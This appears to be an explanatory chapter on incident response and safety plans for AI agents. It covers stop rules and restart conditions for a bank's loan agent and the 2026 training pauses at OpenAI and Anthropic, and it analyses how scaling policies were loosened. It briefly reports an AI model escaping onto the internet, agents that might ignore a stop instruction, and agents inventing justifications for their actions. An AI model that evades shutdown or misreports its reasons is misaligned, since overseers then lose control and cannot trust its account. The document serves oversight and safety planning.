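A complete response rule includes a signal, a level of severity, the person who decides, the first action, a time limit, the people to tell, and a condition for restarting. The bank's rule for wrong document requests might look like this:

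| | Minor | Serious | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | One applicant gets a request for a document already on file | Three applicants do within an hour | A request reaches someone other than the applicant |
| Who decides | Duty officer | Duty officer stops the email, lending manager restarts it | Duty officer stops the agent, lending manager and privacy officer restart it |
| First action | Apologise and report the mistake to the engineers | Hold all unsent email | Hold all unsent email and withdraw the agent's access to applications |
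| Time limit | One working day | 15 minutes, after which software holds the email automatically | 15 minutes from the first report |
| Whom to tell | The applicant | Lending manager the same day, applicants by the next working day | Lending manager and privacy officer within an hour, the applicant within a day |
| Condition for restarting | None, because the agent keeps running | Engineers have found the cause, and the agent passes a new test for it | As for a serious failure, and the bank has checked for other misdirected requests |

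Suppose an update one Saturday stops the agent from opening PDF files. The agent treats every bank statement as missing and emails a needless request every two minutes. Ordinary software compares each request with the documents on file and phones the duty officer after the third mistake. She doesn't know what has gone wrong, but three mistakes are enough reason to hold the agent's emails.

The number of people affected is roughly *r*(*d* + *a*), where *r* is the rate of mistakes, *d* is the time until someone notices, and *a* is the time from then until the agent stops. Here the agent makes 30 mistakes an hour, the software takes six minutes to detect them, and the officer has at most 15 minutes to act, so about ten applicants get a needless email. If she instead spent the day finding out who was allowed to stop the agent, it would needlessly email all 400 people with open applications within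 14 hours. Agreeing in advance shortens *a* but not *d*, so the bank also needs signals that reveal mistakes quickly.

Those signals have to reach the person who must act. InformIT's contents list for *Building Safer Technology* includes a 2025 fault in Wimbledon's automated line-calling. Under the existing procedure, if the system missed a ball, the umpire would make the call or have the players replay the point. But an operator had mistakenly switched off tracking on part of the court, and nobody told the umpire. The system missed three balls before he stopped play.

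Under the bank's rule, any duty officer can stop the email, but only the lending manager can restart it. The rule deliberately makes stopping easier because wrongly stopping means staff chase documents by hand for a few hours, while wrongly carrying on affects another applicant every two minutes. Officers will still hesitate if they expect trouble over a false alarm, so the manager should thank the first one who stops the agent unnecessarily.

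The manager can verify a restart condition such as "when it passes a test with 20 PDF statements", and her colleagues can see whether she did. The condition is easy to leave vague, but "when it is safe" would give her nothing to check, and by Monday afternoon everyone will want the agent back.

### Stopping an agent in the middle of a task

An agent may have half-finished work when someone stops it. For example, if an agent arranging a five-person meeting stops after sending two invitations, two people expect a meeting that may never happen. Shavit and colleagues, who give this example, suggest that an agent should prepare a fallback before it starts, such as a script that would tell those two people it has stopped. They acknowledge that fallbacks become harder to maintain as tasks grow more complicated, and that some might need another agent to carry them out.

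The bank can use a simpler safeguard. Whenever the agent requests a document, ordinary software puts a reminder in an officer's diary, so the officer will return to the application if the agent never does.

An off switch that stops everything is disruptive, so people put off using it. Shavit and colleagues distinguish between halting one category of actions, for example by revoking financial credentials, and shutting the agent down entirely. The bank could stop the agent from paying out loans but let it keep summarizing documents. It should block the payments in the payment system, because a faulty agent might ignore an instruction to stop paying. Engineers also need to check that cancelling a credential ends any session the agent has already opened, and that the switch stops any other agents this one has started.

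The people who can normally stop the agent may be unavailable or unwilling, so Shavit and colleagues propose that more than one party should be able to, including the company that operates the computers it runs on. They also suggest automatic shutdowns when a measure of risk crosses a threshold, like the circuit breakers that halt trading on a stock exchange. A shutdown can itself do harm, for example if the agent is helping in a medical emergency. At the bank the harm is milder, perhaps a delay for an applicant who must pay a deposit by five o'clock, but the rule should still name an officer to take over urgent files.

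The team must then repair what the agent has done, which requires a complete list of the agent's actions. Some actions can be reversed. For example, an officer can cancel payments still in their one-day wait. The team can only correct others, such as the ten emails, for which the bank sends an apology. A person should write the apology and ordinary software should deliver it, because the same agent might make another mistake.

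Before changing anything, the engineers should save the logs, the agent's instructions and the exact version of the model. Outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident could not rerun the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated it. Asking the agent afterwards why it sent the emails is a poor substitute. Shavit and colleagues warn that the agent will probably invent a justification.

### Error budgets

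Engineers who run large online services can use an error budget policy to agree on a response before anything breaks. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) provides one for an imaginary mobile game. The owners first choose a service level objective, such as handling 99.9% of requests successfully. The error budget is the remaining 0.1%. If the game receives a million requests in four weeks, 1,000 of them can fail without exceeding the budget.

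| Event | Agreed response |
|---|---|
| The service meets its objective | The team releases new versions as usual |
| Errors over the past four weeks exceed the budget | The team halts all changes except security fixes and the most urgent repairs until the service meets its objective again |
| One incident uses more than 20% of the four-week budget | The team investigates and takes on at least one top-priority task to address the root cause |
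| One type of outage uses more than 20% of a quarter's budget | The team makes the problem a top priority in its next quarterly plan |
| People disagree about the calculation or the response | The chief technology officer decides |

Developers want to release new features, while the people on call want the service left alone. The two sides settle this disagreement using the budget, a number they accepted earlier. Thurgood stresses that halting changes gives the team permission to concentrate on reliability and is not a punishment. It also addresses a common cause of outages, since he attributes roughly 70% of them to changes.

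Google Cloud describes a policy with milder steps before the halt. An automatic alert warns the reliability engineers that the service may miss its objective. If they need help, they bring in the developers. The reliability engineers block releases only once the 30-day budget has run out and nobody has found the cause. Google Cloud then applies the policy to invented scenarios to illustrate the awkward cases, as the bank did with its Saturday emails.

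The bank can copy the idea but not the whole policy. A halt on changes leaves the current version running, which is reasonable for a game with a few failed requests but not for an agent that sends credit records to strangers. The budget also counts every error equally, although one leaked record matters more than a hundred needless emails. And while a server usually records a failed request automatically, the bank's software may not detect that an email is wrong.

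An error limit is also less reliable when an agent performs few actions, because chance alone can push it over. In Google Cloud's scenarios, a service normally uses half its error budget. With a million requests, that means about 500 errors against a limit of 1,000, and random variation will almost never take it over the limit. If the bank's agent sends 2,000 emails in four weeks, the same objective allows only two errors. An agent that averages one error would exceed that limit by chance about 8% of the time, or roughly once a year. The bank could accept that false alarm or count errors over a longer period. In either case, it could use separate response rules for severe failures.

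### NIST's incident response guidance

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has replaced its 2012 guidance on computer security incidents with *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025). Nelson and colleagues explain that in 2012 incidents were fairly rare, and a separate team usually dealt with each one in a day or two. Incidents are now frequent, and recovery often takes weeks or months. The new guidance therefore makes response part of everyday risk management and advises organisations to share lessons as soon as they learn them, without waiting for recovery to finish.

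An organisation's policy should define an incident and specify which roles have the authority to disconnect or shut down equipment. Staff then declare an incident when an event meets the criteria, so the duty officer doesn't have to argue about whether 30 strange emails count as one.

Nelson and colleagues advise organisations to prioritise incidents rather than handle them in the order they arrive. Staff should consider how important the affected system is, what the incident has done to it and to its data, and how easily they can recover. The guidance also distinguishes escalation, which generally means adding people or time, from elevation, which means involving more senior managers. A duty officer should escalate if she needs three colleagues to phone applicants, and elevate if she wants to close the whole loan service for the weekend.

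Temporary measures need an end date. The guidance distinguishes an emergency workaround, which staff must remove within hours; a temporary one, which they will remove within two weeks; and a permanent solution. At the bank, holding all email is an emergency measure because applicants with incomplete files are waiting. Officers could chase documents by hand for two weeks while the engineers repair the agent. Without a deadline, the bank might keep holding the email and forget about the applicants.

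Some choices are hard to make well in the middle of an attack. If a fraudster is hiding instructions in loan documents, the bank could block him at once or watch him for a day to learn his methods. Nelson and colleagues recommend discussing such a delay with lawyers first and warn that an attacker may use the time to break into other systems. The bank might decide beforehand to watch attackers only in a test copy of its system that contains no real applicants' data.

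The plan should also cover suppliers. A contract should state what a provider may do during an incident, such as deactivating a service immediately, and how the two organisations will exchange information. If the bank's vendor needs a signed form before it can switch the model off, and the person who signs it works only Monday to Friday, a failure on Saturday could continue until Monday.

The guidance covers cybersecurity incidents, which can leave out important failures of AI agents. NIST defines a cybersecurity incident as an event that jeopardises information or a computer system without lawful authority, or that violates security rules or the law. The loan agent sent its needless emails with valid credentials, to the right people, using an approved message, so a security team could reasonably conclude that no incident had occurred. The bank should use the procedure for any failure in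 its safety plan.

### Rehearsing the response

A rule that people have read but never practised may not work when they need it. In June 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ran its first tabletop exercise on AI. According to CISA, the four-hour exercise simulated a security incident in a system that used AI, and people from government and industry practised working together and sharing information. CISA ran a second exercise that September and published its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* in January 2025. The playbook explains how companies can voluntarily tell the agency about AI incidents and vulnerabilities, and what the agency will do with the information.

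In *Thoughts*, the blogger josephtlucas called the first exercise valuable and wanted more of them, but thought "information sharing" was too broad a problem and that it would be better to find out what particular information each organisation lacks and what would motivate it to take part. For instance, the bank needs to know when the model changes, and its vendor needs examples of the model's mistakes.

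CISA's exercise was about cooperation between organisations. It couldn't show whether any one company was able to switch off its own agent. The bank can test that in about an hour:

1. The leader describes the first sign of trouble, and everyone writes down what they would do before discussing it.
2. The leader adds facts in stages. The duty officer is ill, the vendor's support line has closed, and one applicant needs a decision today.
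3. Someone carries out the first action on a test copy of the agent while a colleague times it.
4. The group compares what happened with the rule and changes the rule where it failed.

People are most likely to skip the third step, since talking is easier. But carrying it out may reveal that the officer's password has expired, or that stopping the agent takes 40 minutes when the rule allows 15.

### The evidence on shared understanding and debriefs

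Teams tend to perform better when their members understand the work in the same way. A 2010 meta-analysis by Leslie DeChurch and Jessica Mesmer-Magnus combined the results of 65 studies covering 3,738 teams. It found a correlation of 0.38 between shared understanding and team performance, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If both measures follow a bell curve, a team in the top half for shared understanding has about a 62% chance of being in the top half for performance.

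The correlation between shared understanding and team performance was 0.44 when people rated performance but only 0.31 when researchers used an objective measure, such as a score in a simulation. A team's cohesion and working habits together accounted for 11.6% of the variation in performance, and adding shared understanding raised this to 18.4%.

The studies measured whether team members had matching knowledge, such as the same idea of what counts as a severe failure, and whether they knew who knew what, such as who understood the payment system. People responding to an incident resemble what the researchers call action teams, which coordinate urgent work. In those teams, performance correlated at 0.25 with matching knowledge and at 0.47 with knowing who knows what.

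That difference may not hold. An updated analysis, *The cognitive underpinnings of effective teamwork* (Mesmer-Magnus, Niler and colleagues, 2017), confirmed that shared understanding goes with better performance. But across all types of team, matching knowledge now had the stronger relationship with performance, the reverse of the 2010 result. The bank should aim for both, so everyone needs to know that three wrong emails are a reason to stop and whom to phone about payments.

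Correlations can't show that shared understanding causes success, since success may lead a team to understand its work better. Experiments can help show which causes which. In *The Effectiveness of Teamwork Training on Teamwork Behaviors and Team Performance*, McEwan, Ruissen and colleagues (2017) combined controlled trials of 72 programmes with 8,439 participants and found medium-sized improvements in teamwork and performance. Those programmes trained people in teamwork generally, so the result supports practising together more than using any particular document.

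The evidence is stronger for debriefs, in which a team discusses what happened and what to do differently. The US military developed a version called the after-action review. *Applying after-action reviews to child and family teams*, a plan for a child welfare study, presents these reviews as a way to build shared understanding, and so connects the two lines of research.

In 2013, Scott Tannenbaum and Christopher Cerasoli combined 46 samples and found that debriefs improved performance by 0.67 standard deviations. In 2021, Nathanael Keiser and Winfred Arthur found an improvement of 0.79 standard deviations across 61 studies. If scores follow a bell curve, the average team with a debrief would do better than about 75% of teams without one by the first estimate and 79% by the second.

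*“A debriefer must be neutral” and other debriefing myths*, an article for medical staff, describes the benefit of debriefing as an average improvement of 20 to 25%. The effect is 0.67 standard deviations, which means that the average team moves up about 25 places in a ranking of 100. It doesn't mean that a debriefed team makes a quarter fewer mistakes, because the number of mistakes prevented depends on how much the teams differed to begin with.

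These findings probably apply to the duty officer, the lending manager and the engineers, who, like the people in the studies, must coordinate under pressure. They apply less well when the agent acts before anyone can respond. A surgical team with excellent shared understanding can act within seconds, but the bank's team may be asleep while the agent sends an email every two minutes. Debriefs also help most when the same people soon face a similar task, and with luck the bank will have a severe failure only once in several years, so it should debrief after minor failures and rehearsals too.

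*Conditioning team cognition* (2023), a later meta-analysis, found that shared understanding matters most when a team has little else to help it, such as strong leadership, a clear structure or suitable technology. A written rule and an automatic hold on email are help of this kind. If they work, the bank may depend less on shared understanding during the failures it has planned for, but it will depend on it more when something happens that no rule covers.

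### Were the pauses of 2026 agreed beforehand?

AI companies stopped some of their own work several times in 2026. A company may stop because it is following a rule or because its leaders decided to at an urgent meeting, and outsiders can't always tell which. The clearest proof of prior agreement would be a rule, dated before the incident, that links the signal to the response.

OpenAI's August pause partly meets this test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the pause to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that the Astra model might have critical cybersecurity capabilities. For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release while its staff strengthened the research environments, attacked them to look for weaknesses, and extended the monitoring. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on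 hold for longer while it used smaller runs to check how models behaved and whether the safeguards worked.

The company's Preparedness Framework already required safeguards during the development of any model with "Critical" capabilities, so OpenAI had agreed on one of the signals and a general duty to act. But it also announced that it needed a broader approach than the framework offered, which suggests its leaders worked out at least some of the response that summer. OpenAI wanted "more evidence of alignment" before restarting the largest run, but its statement doesn't specify how much would have been enough.

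The signal for the September pause was clearer because the model reached the internet, which OpenAI's safety case had assumed it could not do. But a written assumption is only part of a response rule, since a company can notice that the assumption has failed and carry on. OpenAI's training guidelines, published the same month, add a procedure, prepared in advance, for pausing all related runs. This will make it easier to check next time whether OpenAI had agreed on its response beforehand, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI had agreed on the September pause before the incident.

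Anthropic also halted external cybersecurity evaluations and some of its training in 2026. This shows that the company was willing to interrupt its work, but not that it had decided beforehand what would trigger a halt. An agent can do as much damage during evaluation as during training, so a rule that halts only training would leave some of the risk in place.

A company can agree in advance on the first step of its response to a failure and leave the later steps open. There is a case for leaving room to improvise, since no rule written in the spring would have anticipated everything that OpenAI learned in July and August, and a rigid one might have stopped the wrong work. But if a particular signal always stops the affected runs, leaders can take their time over the rest of the response while nothing gets worse. Publishing that rule would let outsiders check whether the company followed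 it, though companies can withdraw such promises, and some have.

### Deciding when to tell the people affected

Stopping an agent doesn't help people who don't know it has affected them. In August 2026 OpenAI learned of an incident involving access to a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It told the Australian government on 10 September, 10 to 40 days later.

Nelson and colleagues advise organisations to establish in advance what they must report, to whom and when, starting with the first notice. Such a rule would have given OpenAI a deadline for telling the government. The known dates don't show whether OpenAI had such a rule and broke it, had one that allowed the delay, or decided when to tell the government only after learning of the access.

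Companies have some good reasons to delay warning an organisation whose system has been affected. An early warning may turn out to be false, and a careless one can reveal a weakness before anyone has repaired it. But only the organisation that owns the system can search its records, reset its passwords and warn its users, and it can't start until it knows about the problem. If it keeps detailed access logs for 30 days, a notice that arrives 40 days after the incident began will come after the earliest relevant logs have been deleted.

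The law only partly fills this gap. California's SB 53 gives large AI developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. SB 53 defines such incidents narrowly, and a report to California does not warn a government in Australia.

A response rule can reduce the conflict between speed and accuracy by setting separate deadlines for a first warning and a full account. The warning needs to give only the system involved, the approximate dates, and a person to contact. The bank's contract could require the vendor to warn the bank within 24 hours of suspecting that the vendor's model has exposed applicants' data, and to send a fuller report within a week. The bank would then have to contact the applicants itself, so its own rule should name the person who will do it, including on weekends.

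## How plans turn into paperwork or are loosened

Suppose the bank's plan has reached version 14 three years after launch. Someone has reviewed it every quarter, every entry has an owner, and the lending manager has signed each version. The agent could still be less safe than it was at launch. Staff may have stopped using the plan to make decisions, or its owners may have changed it a little at a time until it allowed whatever they wanted to do. Checking only the dates and signatures would not reveal either problem.

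### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably escaped during the refuelling and ignited on a hot pipe.

BAE Systems, the company responsible for the Nimrod's design, wrote most of the aircraft's safety case, and a Ministry of Defence team completed it the year before the accident. QinetiQ was the independent adviser. The government asked a barrister, Charles Haddon-Cave, to investigate the loss and, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, to assess more broadly how people compile safety cases.

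In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Haddon-Cave called the Nimrod aircraft's safety case "lamentable". The people involved assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as a form to fill in. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified, but gave its customer the impression that it had finished. The Ministry of Defence's team then assessed the remaining hazards on weak grounds and rated the fire risk from the hot pipe as tolerable. QinetiQ supported the result without reading BAE Systems' reports.

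The hazard that probably destroyed the aircraft was therefore already on the list, and someone needed to inspect the pipe. Another brainstorming session would not have helped, nor would a coverage matrix, which would already have had an entry for that hazard.

Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss. Investigators often overestimate how easily others could have foreseen an accident, but he had good grounds here because the people who wrote the safety case had identified the danger and misjudged it. A single accident can't show how often safety cases fail like this, or how many accidents good ones have prevented.

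According to Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'*, he proposed replacing the documents with "risk cases" that are succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and light on documents. The new name was meant to remind authors to look for risks. Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence later considered risk cases and rejected them.

### Safety clutter

Plans also become paperwork when careful people keep adding to them. In *Safety Clutter* (2018), Drew Rae and colleagues gave this name to procedures, documents and activities that people carry out in the name of safety but that do nothing for the safety of the actual work. They describe three ways it builds up, and all of them could happen at the bank:

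- **Duplication.** An officer records the same check in the loan file, the agent's log and a monthly form.
- **Generalisation.** After the agent pays out a bad loan, the bank requires two signatures for every change to any agent, including the one that books meeting rooms.
- **Over-specification.** A rule lists every click an officer must make, so nobody can follow it after the screen changes.

A manager can easily add a rule after an accident, and doing so shows that she has acted. Removing one is harder, because people will blame whoever removed it if something later goes wrong. Rae and colleagues' examples from several organisations explain well how clutter accumulates, but they don't measure how many accidents it causes.

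Reviewers probably check each entry less carefully as a plan grows. A reviewer with two hours can spend five minutes on each entry if the plan has 24, but only 30 seconds if it has 240. That is enough time to see that an entry exists, but not to find out whether it is true.

### Looking for evidence that the plan is right

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. In a 1960 experiment, the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three. Many guessed a rule such as "numbers that go up by two" and tried sets like 8, 10, 12, which fitted. The actual rule was that the numbers had to increase. Only six students found it without first announcing a wrong answer. Trying 1, 2, 3 would have exposed the mistake, because it fits the actual rule but not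 the guess.

Nancy Leveson has argued since 2011 that safety cases encourage a one-sided search for evidence. An engineer asked to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, whereas system safety engineers traditionally look for ways it could be dangerous. She also thinks there is little evidence that safety cases work.

A safety plan is partly protected from becoming paperwork because its writers start with what could fail. But every mitigation they include is a small claim that the system is safe. Once the bank has written "a second officer reviews a random sample", its staff will tend to check that the reviews took place, not whether the reviewers could have missed something.

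Advocates of safety cases reply that a good one includes the evidence against its own conclusion. Feakins and colleagues discuss one critic, Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that writing safety cases harms developers' thinking and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. They answer that safety engineers are supposed to gather evidence about risks throughout a system's development, so they think he is criticising a badly made safety case. But the team behind the Nimrod safety case was also supposed to do this, so the method needs some protection against people who don't use it conscientiously.

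### What frontier AI safety cases leave out

Feakins and colleagues think that safety cases for frontier AI could easily become "paper safety". Safety engineers begin a safety case when development starts and maintain it until the system is retired. In most published work on frontier AI, researchers instead start once a model exists and argue that it is safe to release because tests have found nothing seriously wrong. Airlines trust an engine partly because it hasn't failed a test, but also because engineers made many decisions during its design to prevent failures, which the safety case explains.

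For an AI model, those decisions might include removing material about weapons from the training data. Managers might also consider, before anyone builds a new kind of model, whether its reasoning will be harder to monitor. Feakins and colleagues find little about such choices in the frontier AI literature. They also object to several features of the arguments themselves:

- In one published template, test results directly support the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack. No argument explains why those results are enough.
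- Clymer and colleagues consider only catastrophes that cause billions of dollars of damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model with badly specified goals becomes a hazard only when the expected damage reaches that level, and who would decide.
- Another group implies that a company's safety culture matters only for less capable systems. Feakins and colleagues suspect the reverse, because people understand the most capable systems least.

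Their main argument is that AI developers defend safety cases by pointing to their use in aviation and nuclear power, but that this comparison doesn't support developers who leave out most of what engineers in those industries do.

This is a persuasive criticism of borrowed prestige, but it doesn't show that the older practice works. Feakins and colleagues cite a 2014 finding that three-quarters of British military aircraft had safety cases in a standard graphical notation, which is evidence of popularity. Their own example, on deceptive models and help with weapons, is a diagram based on published research, not a safety case for a real model. OpenAI has since answered part of the criticism by calling for safety cases before it continues certain training runs.

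### Keeping the plan in use

The bank can ask a reviewer to prove the plan wrong. To test the entry "officers read the summary before they decide", she would ignore the training records and pull every file that an officer decided in under 30 seconds. The bank should choose someone who already has doubts about the plan. In a 2001 experiment, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that groups thought of more and better solutions when one member truly disagreed than when one had been told to play devil's advocate.

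The bank can also keep the plan short, with the worst failures and their response rules on the first two pages and the test results in an appendix. But the plan should still state its assumptions, because nobody can revise it properly without them.

Finally, the bank can delete entries that don't affect what anyone does. For each entry, the lending manager asks what someone would do differently if it weren't there. The bank would delete "Staff will use the agent responsibly", since nobody has ever acted on it. It would keep the instructions for switching off the agent even if nobody has used them, because the duty officer would need them if something went wrong on a Saturday.

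An owner could also use a cleanup to remove an inconvenient safeguard. The bank should therefore keep each deleted entry with the reason for its removal, and require the same approval to delete a safeguard as to weaken one.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

The best-documented case of loosening is Anthropic's company-wide *Responsible Scaling Policy*. In version 2.2 (2025), Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Once a model reached a capability threshold, such as significantly helping people with basic technical training to make biological weapons, Anthropic had to introduce specified safeguards.

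If Anthropic couldn't do so at once, it could use interim measures that gave the same assurance. Failing that, it would withdraw the model or delete its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It would also pause training of any model at least as capable until the required security was ready. Anthropic promised to treat a model as having passed a threshold unless it could show that the model had not.

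Anthropic introduced the safeguards for its first major threshold in May 2025, so the pledge still mattered mainly for higher levels of capability. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, replaced that pledge. Anthropic now lists the safeguards it thinks the whole industry needs, but does not commit to following them on its own. It publishes a roadmap of safety goals and grades its own progress. Every three to six months, it publishes a risk report explaining why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks.

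Anthropic still commits to delaying a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It also commits to a delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk of catastrophe, and Anthropic has not yet done the same. These commitments don't cover what may be the most likely situation, in which several companies are close in capability and at least one is careless. Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free, like any company, to pause in any circumstances.

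Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change:

- **Its tests were ambiguous.** Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory studies finished after more powerful models had appeared.
- **Governments had moved slowly.** Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade others to act.
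- **One company might be unable to meet the highest requirements.** It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which says that protecting a model from the most capable states is "currently not possible".

Anthropic said it could have defined the higher levels loosely enough to comply easily, but that this would have undermined the policy's intent. It also argued in the policy that if careful companies paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. In a statement quoted by Firstpost, it also cited "heightened competition".

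*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change by someone at Anthropic, points out that the company could always revise the policy and had said it might do so if competitors did not make similar commitments. It concedes that people could easily have thought Anthropic had bound itself.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator thezvi objects that Anthropic has largely replaced firm barriers to release with arguments that the company itself finds reasonable. He adds that it had already changed some requirements when they became inconvenient. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, find the new version more transparent, though Anthropic reports on itself. They worry that other companies will weaken their own policies, but they still prefer an honest statement to a pledge that a company won't keep.

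Anthropic's strongest reason is feasibility, since a company can't usefully promise to do the impossible. Its argument from ambiguity is weaker, because when a test can't show whether a model is dangerous, a company could act as though it is, as Anthropic had previously promised. The competitive situation Anthropic feared had also, in its own words, "not yet arisen".

### Clauses about competitors

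Anthropic's older policy already included a footnote saying the company might lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a similar clause, which The Decoder reported in *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* when OpenAI introduced it.

| | Anthropic, version 2.2 | Anthropic, version 3.0 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
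|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of competitors | Anthropic might lower safeguards if a rival's unprotected model seriously endangered the world | Anthropic commits to delay only if it clearly leads or if its competitors are careful | OpenAI may adjust safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protection |
| Conditions | Admit the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate | Explain the comparison with competitors. The board and an outside trust must approve the risk report if the comparison plays a major role | Confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment, avoid meaningfully increasing overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival |

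OpenAI's clause is narrower than Anthropic's new policy because a competitor must act before OpenAI can use it. But OpenAI would still judge both its rival's safeguards and its own. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting the framework in August. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* declared that Astra had reached the critical level for cybersecurity, and it still linked to the April 2025 announcement. Later versions of the framework may change or remove the clause or its conditions.

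Both companies rely on the argument that their own contribution to the risk is small if others are already careless. This argument is much stronger for misuse than for loss of control, because it depends on whether the risks overlap. A criminal needs only one unprotected model, so a second one may add little danger. But if each of five companies independently has a 2% chance of losing control of a model, the chance that at least one does is about 9.6%, and the fifth company adds about 1.8 percentage points, almost as much as the first.

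### Telling revision from erosion

A loosened rule isn't always worse, since the first version may have been too strict. The bank has twice given its agent more power. Four questions help a reader judge a change.

**Did the owners make the change before or after they reached the limit?** Suppose a bank's head of lending proposes that officers decide a random tenth of small loans instead of a quarter. He may be learning from experience if he proposes this after six months of good results, but if the branch has missed its target for the past three weeks, he is probably changing the plan so that the misses no longer count as a failure. An early change can also be suspicious if the owners could tell they were about to reach the limit.

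**What new evidence did they have?** The head of lending could show that officers had found almost no faults among the loans they decided. The officers' workload is a reason for the change but not evidence that it is safe. He should also say why the bank can accept paying out an average of nine affected loans, worth up to $18,000, instead of three before it catches a fault.

Approval of a change to a safety plan means more when it comes from someone who gains nothing from the change and can refuse it. If a bank only informs a debt adviser of a change, the adviser's participation is token.

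If the bank raises its $2,000 loan limit by 10% ten times, each change looks minor, but the limit ends up at nearly $5,200. Readers can see this only by comparing the latest version with the first, so the old text has to stay public. The laws that require some developers to publish material changes help here.

Anthropic (2026) keeps a log of changes and the old versions on its website, so readers can apply these questions to two of its decisions. In May 2025, it added more kinds of malicious insider to the attackers that its first major security standard did not have to stop.

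| | Narrower security standard, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | The same month that Anthropic put the standard into effect | Before Anthropic said it had reached the higher levels, but two weeks after it wrote that ruling out one threshold for AI research was becoming harder |
| New evidence | An argument that insiders mattered little to the threats in question, but no new finding | Experience of ambiguous tests and slow governments, but no case of a careless rival forcing its hand |
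| Approval | The board, after consulting the outside trust | The same |
| Old text | Public, with the changes marked | Public, but without marked changes |

The narrower standard looks more like erosion, mainly because of its timing, although Anthropic's argument about insiders may be right. Version 3.0 is harder to classify. The threshold that Anthropic was struggling to rule out would mostly have required security it already had and a written argument about misaligned models, so nothing suggests that it was about to have to pause. But Anthropic gave up a demanding promise before anyone could see whether the company would keep it. Doing so openly lets others criticise the decision but doesn't justify it.

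Later changes tightened some parts of the policy and loosened others. Anthropic gave the trust power to approve outside reviewers, and it now discloses when it has redacted something. It also twice revised its threshold for automated AI research. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from July 2026, a model doesn't cross that threshold if AI progress is steady overall, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI tools. Anthropic says it wants to detect accelerating progress.

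Small changes of wording can also loosen a plan. In version 3.0, Anthropic promised that "separate internal reviewers" would examine each risk report. In version 3.4, it promises only "comprehensive internal feedback", which could come from the people who wrote the report. In the log, Anthropic mentions a change to how it uses internal feedback but describes the update as mostly clarification. Readers have to compare the two versions to see that the promise of separate reviewers was removed.

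Owners can also loosen a rule without editing it. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) describes a dispute about GPT-5.3-Codex, the first OpenAI model to reach "high" cybersecurity risk. Critics said the Preparedness Framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which this one had not shown it could do. Whichever reading is correct, a marked-up copy of the framework would show no change. The bank can guard against this by recording each interpretation beside the rule, with a date and a name.

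It also matters who remains to object when a plan is loosened. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a *Financial Times* report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

A reader with a long series of versions can count how many corrections loosened the plan's limits and how many tightened them. If the limits were as likely to be too loose as too strict, about half of the corrections should tighten them, and the chance that at least nine out of ten would loosen them is about 1%. But cautious owners start with strict limits, so some imbalance is natural. The count should also include safeguards added in exchange for looser limits. The bank, for example, added a loan limit, a daily total and a day's wait when it let its agent approve loans. If it later drops these safeguards, the applicants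 will lose the protection they got in return for the agent's new authority, even though the agent will keep that authority.
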